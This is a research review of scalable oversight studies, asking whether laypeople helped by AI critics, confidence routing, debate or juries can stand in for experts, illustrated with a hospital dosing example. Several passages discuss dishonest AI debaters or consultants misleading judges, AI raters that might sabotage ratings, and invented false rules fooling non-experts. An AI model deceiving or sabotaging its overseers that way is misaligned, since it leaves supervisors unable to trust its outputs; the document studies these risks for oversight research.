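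A more ambitious reply is that the critic could supply the standard, since it was probably trained on more text about gentamicin than any pharmacist has read. It might well flag the missing blood tests, but the manager would still have to judge whether its list was complete, and a missing item is harder to notice than a wrong one. Researchers could test this reply by asking laypeople with AI help and pharmacists to write separate lists of requirements for several kinds of protocol. The standards argument would fail for dosing if the laypeople's lists regularly contained everything the pharmacists considered essential. Even then, someone would have to choose between a surer cure and a lower risk of deafness, and patients have as much claim to make that choice as pharmacists do.

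### Patterns

The protocol decides how often to give the drug from an estimate of how fast the kidneys clear the blood, in millilitres per minute:

(140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 for women.

Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, so a low blood level normally means the kidneys are working well. A bedridden 88-year-old woman weighs 45 kg and has a creatinine level of 0.4. The formula gives 69, and the protocol prescribes a dose every 24 hours for any result of 60 or above. The critic repeats the calculation and also gets 69.

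But creatinine comes from muscle, and this patient has hardly any, so her level would be low even if her kidneys were failing. If they really clear 35 millilitres a minute, for which the protocol prescribes a dose every 48 hours, she is getting twice as much gentamicin as she should. A hospital pharmacist would probably be suspicious on seeing the patient's age and weight, because the formula goes wrong in the same way for many frail patients.

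A current AI model may also recognize this trap, since it is common knowledge among clinicians. The patterns argument is about errors that the critic shares with the AI it is checking. If ten critics each had an independent 30% chance of overlooking the trap, the chance that all ten would overlook it would be about six in a million. If they shared the same blind spot, that chance would still be 30%, and the manager would see ten critics in agreement.

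*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to expect undetected systematic errors when AI does safety research. Training on human ratings removes the errors that raters notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated where raters don't look. AI systems also make mistakes that people would not make. For example, an AI doing safety research might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. And models that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the same point about companies that use AI to verify AI, and warns that this creates false confidence.

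These reasons support expert review only up to a point. If pharmacists rated the protocols, training would leave the errors that pharmacists overlook. Bowkis and colleagues cite physicists' long belief in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, as an example of experts sharing a mistake. They think that choosing and training judges more carefully will probably not be enough. Physicists corrected their mistake through experiments, but nobody can safely release a dangerous AI to check whether a reassuring assessment of it was wrong. A hospital is better placed, because a blood test would soon show that the woman was getting too much gentamicin, if the protocol required one.

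There is also evidence that a single expert is a weak safeguard. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) tested AI models on medical answers written by other models. The best model identified the specific error in 80% of the flawed answers, and one clinician did so in 34%. On a separate set about surgery, a majority vote of three clinicians identified 85% of the errors and the best model 82%, although the clinicians judged only 39 flawed sentences. Because experts decided what counted as an error, neither result covers errors those experts missed.

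The most direct reply to the patterns argument is a post from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. It assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. In the proposed debate, the AI attacking a claim may overwrite up to a fraction ε of the human answers. With unlimited computing power on both sides, the defender can win only with an argument that survives any such change. If ε were 2%, the attacker could reverse every answer that took the woman's low creatinine as a sign of healthy kidneys. The defender would then need other evidence, such as her measured blood levels.

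The fraction of questions people get wrong depends on which questions one counts. People might be wrong about 2% of ordinary dosing questions but most questions about frail patients, and two AIs could spend the whole debate on frail patients. A commenter on the post raised the opposite problem. If every answer relevant to a dispute fits within the 2%, the attacker can overwrite them all, and an honest defender loses.

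If the patterns argument is right, laypeople with an AI critic will catch arithmetic slips much more reliably than traps like the creatinine one. Researchers could test this by planting both kinds of error in a set of protocols and giving the set to these laypeople as well as to pharmacists. If the laypeople caught the traps about as often as the pharmacists, the argument would fail for dosing.

### Audit

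Another question in the comments on the AISI post was how to measure ε when there are no trusted answers to check people's answers against. One suggestion was to give a sample of questions to teams with more expertise and more time. Another was to raise ε until the method stopped producing useful work and then lower it a little, which the commenter who suggested it admitted "isn't amazing". This would show how much error the method could tolerate while still producing useful work, but not how much error people make.

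The hospital has the same problem. Suppose the manager and her critic review 200 protocols and reject 30. All 30 may deserve rejection, or the dangerous ones may be among the 170 she approved. She can't tell which from her confidence or the critic's agreement. Good results from laypeople reviewing contracts would be encouraging, but contracts contain different kinds of errors. According to the audit argument, she can only find out by comparing her verdicts with answers that pharmacists trust.

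Recchia and colleagues explain that a simple verdict is not enough for this comparison. If the manager rejects the protocol because of a mistaken objection about weight, while the real fault is the creatinine formula, a yes-or-no score counts her decision as correct, even though she was right by luck and may not be next time. The AI models in their tests showed a similar gap. On science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as two stronger models at saying whether a solution was flawed, but worse at identifying the error. Expert answers to such questions take a lot of work to produce. Of 319 medical items in the collection, expert annotators marked only 222 as reliable enough to use.

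Bowkis and colleagues make the audit argument when they propose what amounts to sandwiching, with experts supplying the trusted answers. The best reply to that argument is their other suggestion, to use research problems that people have already solved but the AI has not seen, so that the known result replaces the expert's opinion. The hospital could similarly compare the blood levels that a protocol should produce with levels measured in past patients. This could catch errors that pharmacists share, but someone would still have to say which levels are safe, and collecting enough data on rare patients might take years.

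To refute the audit argument, researchers would have to predict how accurate assisted laypeople will be in a new field before any expert in that field has checked their work. They might base the prediction on results from other fields, or on how often independent reviewers agree. The predictions would have to hold in many fields, and experts would still need to check each one until enough had proved accurate that researchers could rely on them without expert confirmation.

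## The case for dividing the work between AI raters and people

Supervisors can let an AI rate the outputs it rates well and send the rest to people, with help that does not push them towards a verdict. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues set out this position in a December 2024 post about their work at Google DeepMind. They call the division of cases "hybridization" and the help "rater assistance".

On this view, people only have to do better than the AI on the cases sent to them, so they need not be experts or better than the AI overall. Jain and colleagues expect people to keep doing better on some cases as AI improves, because AI ability is uneven and a model that is better on average may still fail at particular problems. An AI rater might also sabotage its ratings, and society has far more practice guarding against dishonest people than against dishonest AIs. Their last reason is that people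 are by definition more accurate on questions about what people want. A commenter on the 2024 post called this a convenient assumption that breaks down on hard problems. People answer differently in different contexts, and sometimes reject their own answer when asked about it.

### Routing by confidence

Jain and colleagues tested the idea on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's AI assistant, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters had to decide whether each sentence was accurate. In an answer about why some lakes are green, for instance, a rater might check the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilise algae.

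The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. The researchers selected them for general competence, not for skill at checking facts, and let them search the web. Individual ratings were correct 75.1% of the time. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average, and the majority vote was correct 80.6% of the time.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. That verdict was correct 87.7% of the time, well above the rate for the human majority.

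The repeated runs also provided a measure of the AI's confidence. If 30 of 40 usable runs rated a sentence accurate, the AI's confidence in that verdict was 0.75. This measure was fairly well calibrated, meaning it roughly matched how often the AI was right. Jain and colleagues kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority vote everywhere else. This rule, called routing by confidence, raised accuracy to 89.3%.

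The published percentages show where the improvement came from. The AI alone rated about 1,682 of the 1,918 sentences correctly. Its confidence was 0.62 or lower on 280 of them, and on those it was right 60.5% of the time, or about 169 times. The human majority was right on 71.3% of the same sentences, or about 200. Replacing the AI's verdicts with theirs therefore adds about 30 correct ratings, and 1,712 out of 1,918 is 89.3%. In general,

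gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases).

Here that is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points. Sending people more cases would not necessarily help, because on the other 1,638 sentences the AI was right about 92% of the time and the human majority only about 82%. (An appendix to the study gives the overall majority vote as 84.7%, not 80.6%, but people would still trail the AI on those sentences.)

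Routing removed about one in eight of the AI's errors. Of the roughly 205 that remained, about 125 were in sentences the AI was confident about, so no person looked at them. If an AI is confidently wrong about frail patients' kidneys and cases are routed by confidence, the pharmacist will not see those cases.

The 89.3% is probably slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues had no separate set for tuning and chose the threshold of 0.62 after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences. However, a range of other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the improvement did not depend on that exact value.

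### Help that leaves the verdict open

The AI rater had collected a lot of material on the 280 difficult sentences, and some of it might be useful to people even when the rater's verdict was wrong. In the researchers' example, the AI checks a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C. It finds a health page recommending 40 mg a day for adults and a database listing 58.8 mg per 100 g of strawberries. It concludes that strawberries are a good source, rates the sentence accurate and reports 95% confidence.

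Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with no help by showing different parts of this material to separate groups of raters. They tested for over-reliance, which is accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. They counted a form of help as causing over-reliance if raters who had it did significantly worse than unassisted raters on sentences the AI had misjudged. The table gives the accuracy of individual ratings on the 280 sentences. The 45% is calculated from other figures in the study, which does not report it directly.

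| Help shown to raters | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The AI judged about 60 of every 100 of these sentences correctly. Showing raters its reasoning and verdicts led to about nine more correct ratings among those 60, but between six and seven fewer among the other 40. Showing only the quotations added about five correct ratings and lost none. Raters could use a quotation about vitamin C without accepting the AI's conclusion from it.

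Adding the confidence score to the reasoning and verdicts also caused over-reliance, as did showing a verdict and a confidence score without evidence. A verdict alone did not cause statistically clear over-reliance, and search results without selected quotations made almost no difference. In another version, raters saw two complete AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, much like a one-round debate. This avoided over-reliance, but accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of unassisted raters. The raters may have ignored the arguments, which contained twice as much text as any other form of help, and the AI had not been trained to argue both sides.

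The researchers had warned raters in several places that the AI might be misleading. In a follow-up, they offered to double raters' hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unassisted raters on the sentences the AI had misjudged, so warnings and extra pay were apparently less effective than leaving the verdict out.

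The advantage of quotations is less certain than it appears in the table. Its p-value was 0.023, so a difference that large would arise by chance in about one comparison in 43. But with nine comparisons against the unassisted group, the chance of at least one such result would be nearly one in five if the comparisons were independent and no form of help worked. In the follow-up with the bonus, raters with quotations scored 72.4% and those without scored 68.9%, a difference in the same direction but too small to rule out chance.

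Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who had the quotations and took a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and routing with these votes reached 91.3% on the full set, the study's best result. However, these raters could have taken part in earlier rounds, whereas the 89.3% came from the first round. The extra two points therefore combine the effect of the quotations with the effect of practice.

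### What practice changed

In a later round, Jain and colleagues drew on the same pool of raters and again had people rate all 1,918 sentences. Unassisted individuals were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first round. Routing with their majority votes gave 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations. Since practised raters came within a point of the 91.3% without help, much of the earlier improvement may have come from the raters rather than the help.

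On the 280 difficult sentences, the quotations no longer made a significant difference to individual raters. The AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

The likely explanation is that quotations give beginners good evidence that practised raters can find themselves. Seeing the AI's verdicts pulls raters towards its answers, which are right on only 60.5% of these sentences, and this can lower the accuracy of a rater who would otherwise get 74% right more than that of one who would get 67%. The experiment did not isolate these causes, and the raters had also gained experience on other teams' fact-checking tasks. The results still suggest that help designed for beginners needs testing again before experts use it.

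*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2025 paper, argues that experiments neglect learning and so keep people from adapting how they work with AI. The DeepMind raters demonstrably learned to check facts, but they may not have learned when to trust the AI.

### How combinations usually perform

Most earlier experiments had people and AI work on the same cases together, usually with a person making the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect, but better than people alone by 0.64.

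The effect of combining people and AI depended on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations. One team in the sample used the same design for several tasks. In judging fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

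Routing fits this pattern because it lets the AI work alone where it is stronger and gives people a set of cases on which they do better. Only three of the earlier experiments had tried something similar, by assigning separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been chance.

However, people did not always benefit from help, even when they outperformed the AI. They did better than the AI on DeepMind's 280 sentences, but eight of the nine forms of help brought no significant improvement. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that showing people explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference on average.

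The type of participant made no significant difference either, although the samples ranged from crowdworkers to doctors. This is weak evidence against the need for expertise, because the results depended on whether people outperformed the AI they worked with, and training in the field is one way to do that. A doctor and a layperson could therefore get opposite results from the same diagnostic AI.

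The experiments varied widely and predate current models, so the average loss is not a general rule. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a more recent question-answering study, teams of people and AIs answered 81.7% of questions correctly, while the best AI on each team answered about three quarters correctly. The people got little more than a third right alone, and in the teams they gave an answer that neither AI had suggested only 7.7% of the time.

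### A harder test of routing

Rishub Jain, first author of the DeepMind study, later led a test on a wider range of tasks, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). The test compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with more than 420 people who had no specialist training. The questions came from nine existing datasets and covered specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and the detection of deception.

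Routing by confidence barely improved accuracy, from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%, a difference of about four of the 952 test questions. The experiment was far too small to show whether a gain of that size was real. The AI was wrong and the people's majority vote was right on 8.9% of all questions, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78%.

The AI's confidence also did little to identify those questions. On the three deception datasets, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Yet on two of these datasets, people and AI tended to make different mistakes. People noticed manipulation attempts and familiar patterns of fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. A supervisor could have used both sets of strengths, but not by relying on the AI's confidence to divide the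 work.

The AI's help again improved people's accuracy mainly when the AI was right. On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident, people saw its two most likely answers with brief explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

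Xu and colleagues also had the AI break questions into smaller ones and pass the uncertain parts to people. This failed completely at detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the AI produced questions about gardening but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. People could therefore answer every question they received without checking for deception.

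Eleven of the 122 questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions. The AI got all eleven wrong, and so did the majority vote of unassisted people. Routing moved these questions from the AI to people who could not answer them either. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the results might be very different with domain experts, especially on questions like these.

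### Who supplies the standard

Routing therefore requires an AI whose confidence indicates when it is likely to be right, and people who can correctly judge the cases it gets wrong. DeepMind's fact-checking task met both conditions with general online raters. The study does not show that such raters would be enough for pharmacology or contract law, where finding a relevant page is often easier than understanding it. It also does not show how much experts would have added, or what share of the gap was closed, because no group of experts rated the sentences for comparison.

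The study still depended on skilled people. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking judged every sentence, and their majority verdict was treated as the correct label. Another group of skilled raters wrote the demonstrations used to train the AI to check facts. If those raters count as the experts, the study does not meet Cotra's strict rule for sandwiching, because the AI learned from their work.

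Jain and colleagues also needed the trusted labels to see that the AI's confidence was calibrated, that 0.62 was a good threshold, and that verdicts misled raters while quotations did not. They expect such labels to become harder to collect as AI improves, and think there may already be no good way to produce them for some subjects, such as moral reasoning.

*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes an organisation that wants to release as many AI answers as possible without human review while keeping their error rate below a set limit. The organisation relies on experts to evaluate a number of the AI's outputs by the standards they apply to their own work, and uses the results to decide which answers to release and which to pass to an expert. The paper also proves a lower bound on the human effort required.

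The hospital's pharmacists would have to rate a sample that included protocols on which the AI was confident, because otherwise nobody would know how often it was confidently wrong. A new model could make different mistakes with the same confidence, so the pharmacists would have to rate a fresh sample whenever the hospital changed models.

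## Does debate help a judge who lacks the skill to check?

Routing cases by an AI's confidence leaves people with the ones that are hard for the AI, and they may need help to judge these well. Debate is meant to provide that help, but whether it can replace expertise depends on what the judge lacks.

A judge may lack information or skill. Khan's judges lacked information because they could not read the story, while the bakery owner lacked the skill to check her contract. One way to tell which is missing is to give the judge all the material and plenty of time. A judge who then does as well as an expert lacked only information.

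Only an experiment with a skill gap can show whether debate replaces expertise. Most early experiments created an information gap instead.

### Debates over a hidden text

The first results were discouraging. In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, and a second paper that year reported the same for two-turn debates.

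Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let debates run longer and found a clear benefit. Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories of around 28,000 characters, which the debaters could read and the judge could not. On each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge decided when to stop and received a score of

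log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Moving from 80% to 90% on the right answer was worth 0.17, enough to justify three more rounds. Putting 99% on the wrong answer cost more than 6.6, so judges had good reason not to overstate their confidence.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation that a better debater might have found. In consultancy, 52% of the mistakes came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence, which a better consultant would presumably do more often. Michael and colleagues therefore expect debate's advantage to grow as AI gets better at arguing. But they found no difference between debate and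 consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues used stronger AI debaters on the same kind of hidden story. After a debate, human judges answered 88% of questions correctly, compared with 60% for those without help, and AI judges answered 76% correctly, compared with 48%. Accuracy rose further when the researchers selected debaters for persuasiveness.

In these experiments, a genuine quotation from a short story could often settle the question, and any adult who reads well could understand it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues removed most of that advantage in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) by including mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge, a weaker AI, could read in full. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate had little or no effect in such settings. Some of debate's earlier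 success probably came from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge assess it.

### Five people who could not program

Researchers at New York University created a real skill gap by giving computer code to people who had never programmed. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots, each with equal numbers of debates and consultancies. The five judges, who had worked on Khan's experiments, saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output the function would produce. They could question the AIs and use a search engine.

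The judges answered correctly in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies. The pilots used only eight questions, so the difference of three answers means little, but consultancy was the condition in which a dishonest AI was expected to fool people.

The AIs were bad at defending wrong answers. One function counted the sentences that begin with the word "I". The correct answer for "Hello world" is 0, but a consultant assigned to defend 1 talked about the function's "metaphorical analysis" of sentence beginnings. Another consultant claimed that 14 was less than 5. A judge could distrust these arguments without knowing any programming. In the first pilot, with GPT-4 Turbo, the arguments stayed vague whatever the prompt. In the second, Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the prompt suggested misleading anyone, and it sometimes switched sides on easy questions. Harder questions reduced the refusals,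 but the AI defending the right answer then also made mistakes.

Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned the same function. It looks like a routine for writing a number in another base, but as printed it subtracts the base at each step instead of dividing by it. For the number 8 and base 3, it returns 222. The other option was 22, which is 8 in base 3. An honest debater could have pointed to the subtraction operator, but the judge would still have had to understand what it did.

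The judges hardly used the search engine. Some searched for a variable name, not knowing that the programmer can choose any name. The postmortem describes this as a serious weakness, because a dishonest AI could invent consistent but false rules for the programming language, and only an outside source would expose them. A commenter suggested that judges should ask both AIs what to search for.

The project's author dropped the design and does not count the result against debate. If a lone dishonest AI can't fool people, debate has no problem to solve, so the setting was not a valid test. This is reasonable as long as it also applies to a perfect score for debate, which would have been just as uninformative.

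### Ten unfamiliar subjects

Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) used more capable debaters and many more judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They ran five experiments with 507 people recruited through Prolific. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules, nuclear fusion and the 3D printing of organs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in a pair over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

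The study accounted for what judges already believed. Each judge first chose between two general claims, for instance that people have built aircraft that can fly faster than sound, or that nobody has done so reliably. The researchers then grouped judges by whether they had chosen the true claim or the false one. The groups were usually similar in size, and where they were not, the researchers randomly removed some members of the larger group.

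Participants then chose between two specific statements. In the aircraft example, one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The other was that the United States funded exploratory research and gave up. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will probably choose the statement about research. Participants chose again after reading the debate.

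If most of the judges had been well informed, they would have scored well even if the debate had taught them nothing. With a balanced sample, the researchers could count how many people a debate corrected and how many it misled.

In the main experiment, 92 people answered a question, judged a debate about it, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 people in consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The table shows who changed their minds, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

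| | Began wrong, switched to the right answer | Began right, switched to the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

A consultant arguing alone moved people towards the truth and away from it at about the same rate. When an opponent also argued, people gave up false answers about three times as readily as true ones. This result, which did not depend on quotations from a hidden text, is encouraging evidence that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

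The final accuracy is much less impressive. Judges chose between two statements, so guessing would score 50%, and 92 people guessing would get 53 or more right about 9% of the time. Judges began below 50% partly because the researchers had made the false statements plausible. If the debates had only made everyone discard their first answer and guess, accuracy would still have risen by nearly nine points, more than half of the reported gain. The pattern of switching suggests that the debates did more than that, but 42% of verdicts were still wrong, and a developer who trained an AI on them would reward the false statement in each of those cases.

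Carro and colleagues had no experts judge the statements, so we can't calculate what share of the gap between judges and experts was closed by debate. If we assume experts would get 95% right, debate closed about 30% of the gap. Judges who began with a false general belief went from 20% to 44.4% correct, so they were still wrong more often than right. Those who began with a true one went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own.

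It is also doubtful that this was mainly a skill gap. The participants had agreed not to look anything up, and Carro and colleagues explain that the questions were hard because their content was specialised and did not require long chains of reasoning. A few minutes with a search engine would probably have settled many of them. In the aircraft debate, the honest AI stated that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and that the United States had banned supersonic flights over its territory in 1973. Its opponent replied that a country cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Without certified quotations, the judge had to decide whose facts to believe. A layperson judging specialist work also has to do this, but may have to follow a specialist's reasoning too, which the experiment did not test.

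Before reading any debate, GPT-5.2 answered 85% of these questions correctly and Gemini 3 Flash answered 93%. Anyone willing to trust such a model would do far better by asking it directly, but debate is meant for when people can't assume that the AI is honest.

Another 89 participants read a debate and then answered a different question about the same subject. For instance, a participant might learn from the debate over the ban that supersonic airliners existed, then have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The group scored 58.4%, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the correction carries over to related questions. But the margin of error runs from 49% to 67%, so they may have done no better than guessing.

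### When judges already have strong opinions

Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, looked for judges with strong beliefs and gave them claims about COVID-19. Experts had labeled the 121 claims by comparing them with journal articles. Debate beat consultancy by 4% to 10% across claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

Judges with mainstream beliefs gained up to 15.2% in accuracy on the COVID-19 claims, and sceptical judges who had at first misjudged claims gained 4.7%. In Carro's experiment, people who began with a false belief gained more than the others, although the groups were small. Strength of belief could explain the difference, since it is easier to change someone's mind about mirror molecules than about vaccines. This is only a guess, because the studies also differ in other ways.

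Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy in Rahman's study and 57.6% in Carro's. But Carro's judges started from a lower level and knew less about the subjects, so the two figures don't show that one kind of debate worked better. In both studies, debate helped people who already believed something false, but they were still hard to use as supervisors. A hospital manager who is wrongly sure that low creatinine means healthy kidneys would belong to this group.

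### What juries added

If one judge is unreliable, several might do better. Suppose three judges are each right with probability p, independently of each other. The majority is then right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.6, this gives 64.8%, an improvement of 4.8 percentage points. For p = 0.4, it gives 35.2%, so the vote makes a poor judge less accurate.

To test voting, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the experiments, so the members of a group never met. With a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best human result in the paper.

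However, the 65.3% is an average of two results. The weighted vote was right 86.1% of the time in groups where most members had started with a true general belief, but only 44.4% of the time in groups where most had started with a false one. The researchers chose to have equal numbers of each kind of group. In a field where most laypeople start out with the same wrong idea, a jury of laypeople would probably be right closer to 44% of the time, and nobody would know this without finding out which idea was right.

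Discussing the debate did not help either. In a separate experiment, groups of two to four people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. When people instead deliberated with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Judges' confidence was a more useful sign of whether a verdict was right. Across the debate and deliberation experiments, 61.3% of verdicts after the debate were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left little more than a quarter of the verdicts. A supervisor could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert, but about one in four of the confident verdicts would still be wrong.

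Carro and colleagues used prompts to give AI judges true or false starting beliefs, then had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reach a consensus. Discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When panels of this model could disagree, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a lone judge with the wrong answer. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, but these judges also had different personas, so the improvement may not be due to the mix of models.

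Single AI judges without planted beliefs gained little from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, the only significant gain. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues note a similar pattern in Kenton's results, where debate could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. They suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is moderate. Human judges would then be an exception, because they gained from debate even though they were presumably the furthest below Claude Opus 4.5.

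### When an AI judge can use a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, tried to predict which judges would benefit from debate. Its judges were AI models that could see the whole task, either one of 976 programming-contest problems or one of 120 visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids. The puzzles involved a gap in skill, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of them alone and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

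One AI, the proposer, wrote a solution and defended it. A critic said whether it agreed, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition, consultancy, had no critic, but the proposer could choose its own answer, so it did not have to defend one it thought was wrong. This makes consultancy a stronger baseline than in the experiments that assigned answers.

The paper measures judges by macro-F1, the average of a score for identifying correct solutions and a score for identifying incorrect ones. This measure penalises a judge who approves everything. In one pairing, such a judge would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of 0.378.

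| Stronger model / judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge's own checking, without and with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4, not significant | 82%, 31% |
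| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant | 67%, 53% |

In the three pairings where the critic helped, it mostly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions, for example by giving an input on which a program would fail. The critic in these pairings was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge worked through the problem before deciding. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage over the judge, and the judge more often summarised the critic's opinion without checking it. The critic's advantage and the judge's own work on the problem always appeared together, so five pairings can't show whether either would be enough alone. The paper presents this explanation as a well-supported hypothesis, not a general law.

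Argument after the critic's opening statement added almost nothing. In the pairings that benefited from debate, judges who saw only the solution and that statement gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The theory of debate relies on long exchanges to narrow a dispute until a weak judge can settle it, but here most of the benefit came from a single critique.

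In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), by the same researchers, added mathematics problems and also reported plain accuracy. The critic raised accuracy by about 11 points in both puzzle pairings and by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair on code. On mathematics, the larger Qwen pair gained 2.5 points and the gpt-oss pair, which had not benefited on code, gained 5.0.

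In the update, the judge's recall (roughly the share of cases it labelled correctly) for the larger Qwen pair was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this difference arises because critics make mistakes on harder problems. Elasky and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, even though they had prompted it to verify the solution for itself.

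This is hard to reconcile with checking rates of over 90%, but those rates cover only the verdicts that turned out to be right, so they don't measure how carefully a judge worked when the critic was misleading it. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after a debate was also within three points of the critic's, as it would be if the judge had copied the critic. A supervisor who copies a better critic will get better labels but does not independently check the critic.

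A commenter called this set-up a "scaffolded grader" rather than a debate, because the critic could agree with the proposer and neither AI was trying to deceive the judge. Elasky and colleagues accepted that it was not adversarial and plan to test an adversarial version. Their tasks also have answers that a program can score. To check an objection, the judge only had to trace some code or compare two grids, which takes patience but seldom much background knowledge. Elasky and colleagues don't know whether the result would hold for work like designing experiments, and the same doubt applies to checking a contract or a dosing protocol.

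### When the advisers settle it between themselves

Another proposal has the AI advisers work together instead of opposing each other, which leaves the judge with much less to do. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues had two AI advisers look for the point on which they disagreed, examine the evidence and change their answers if persuaded. The judge, a much weaker model, then read the exchange and answered the question.

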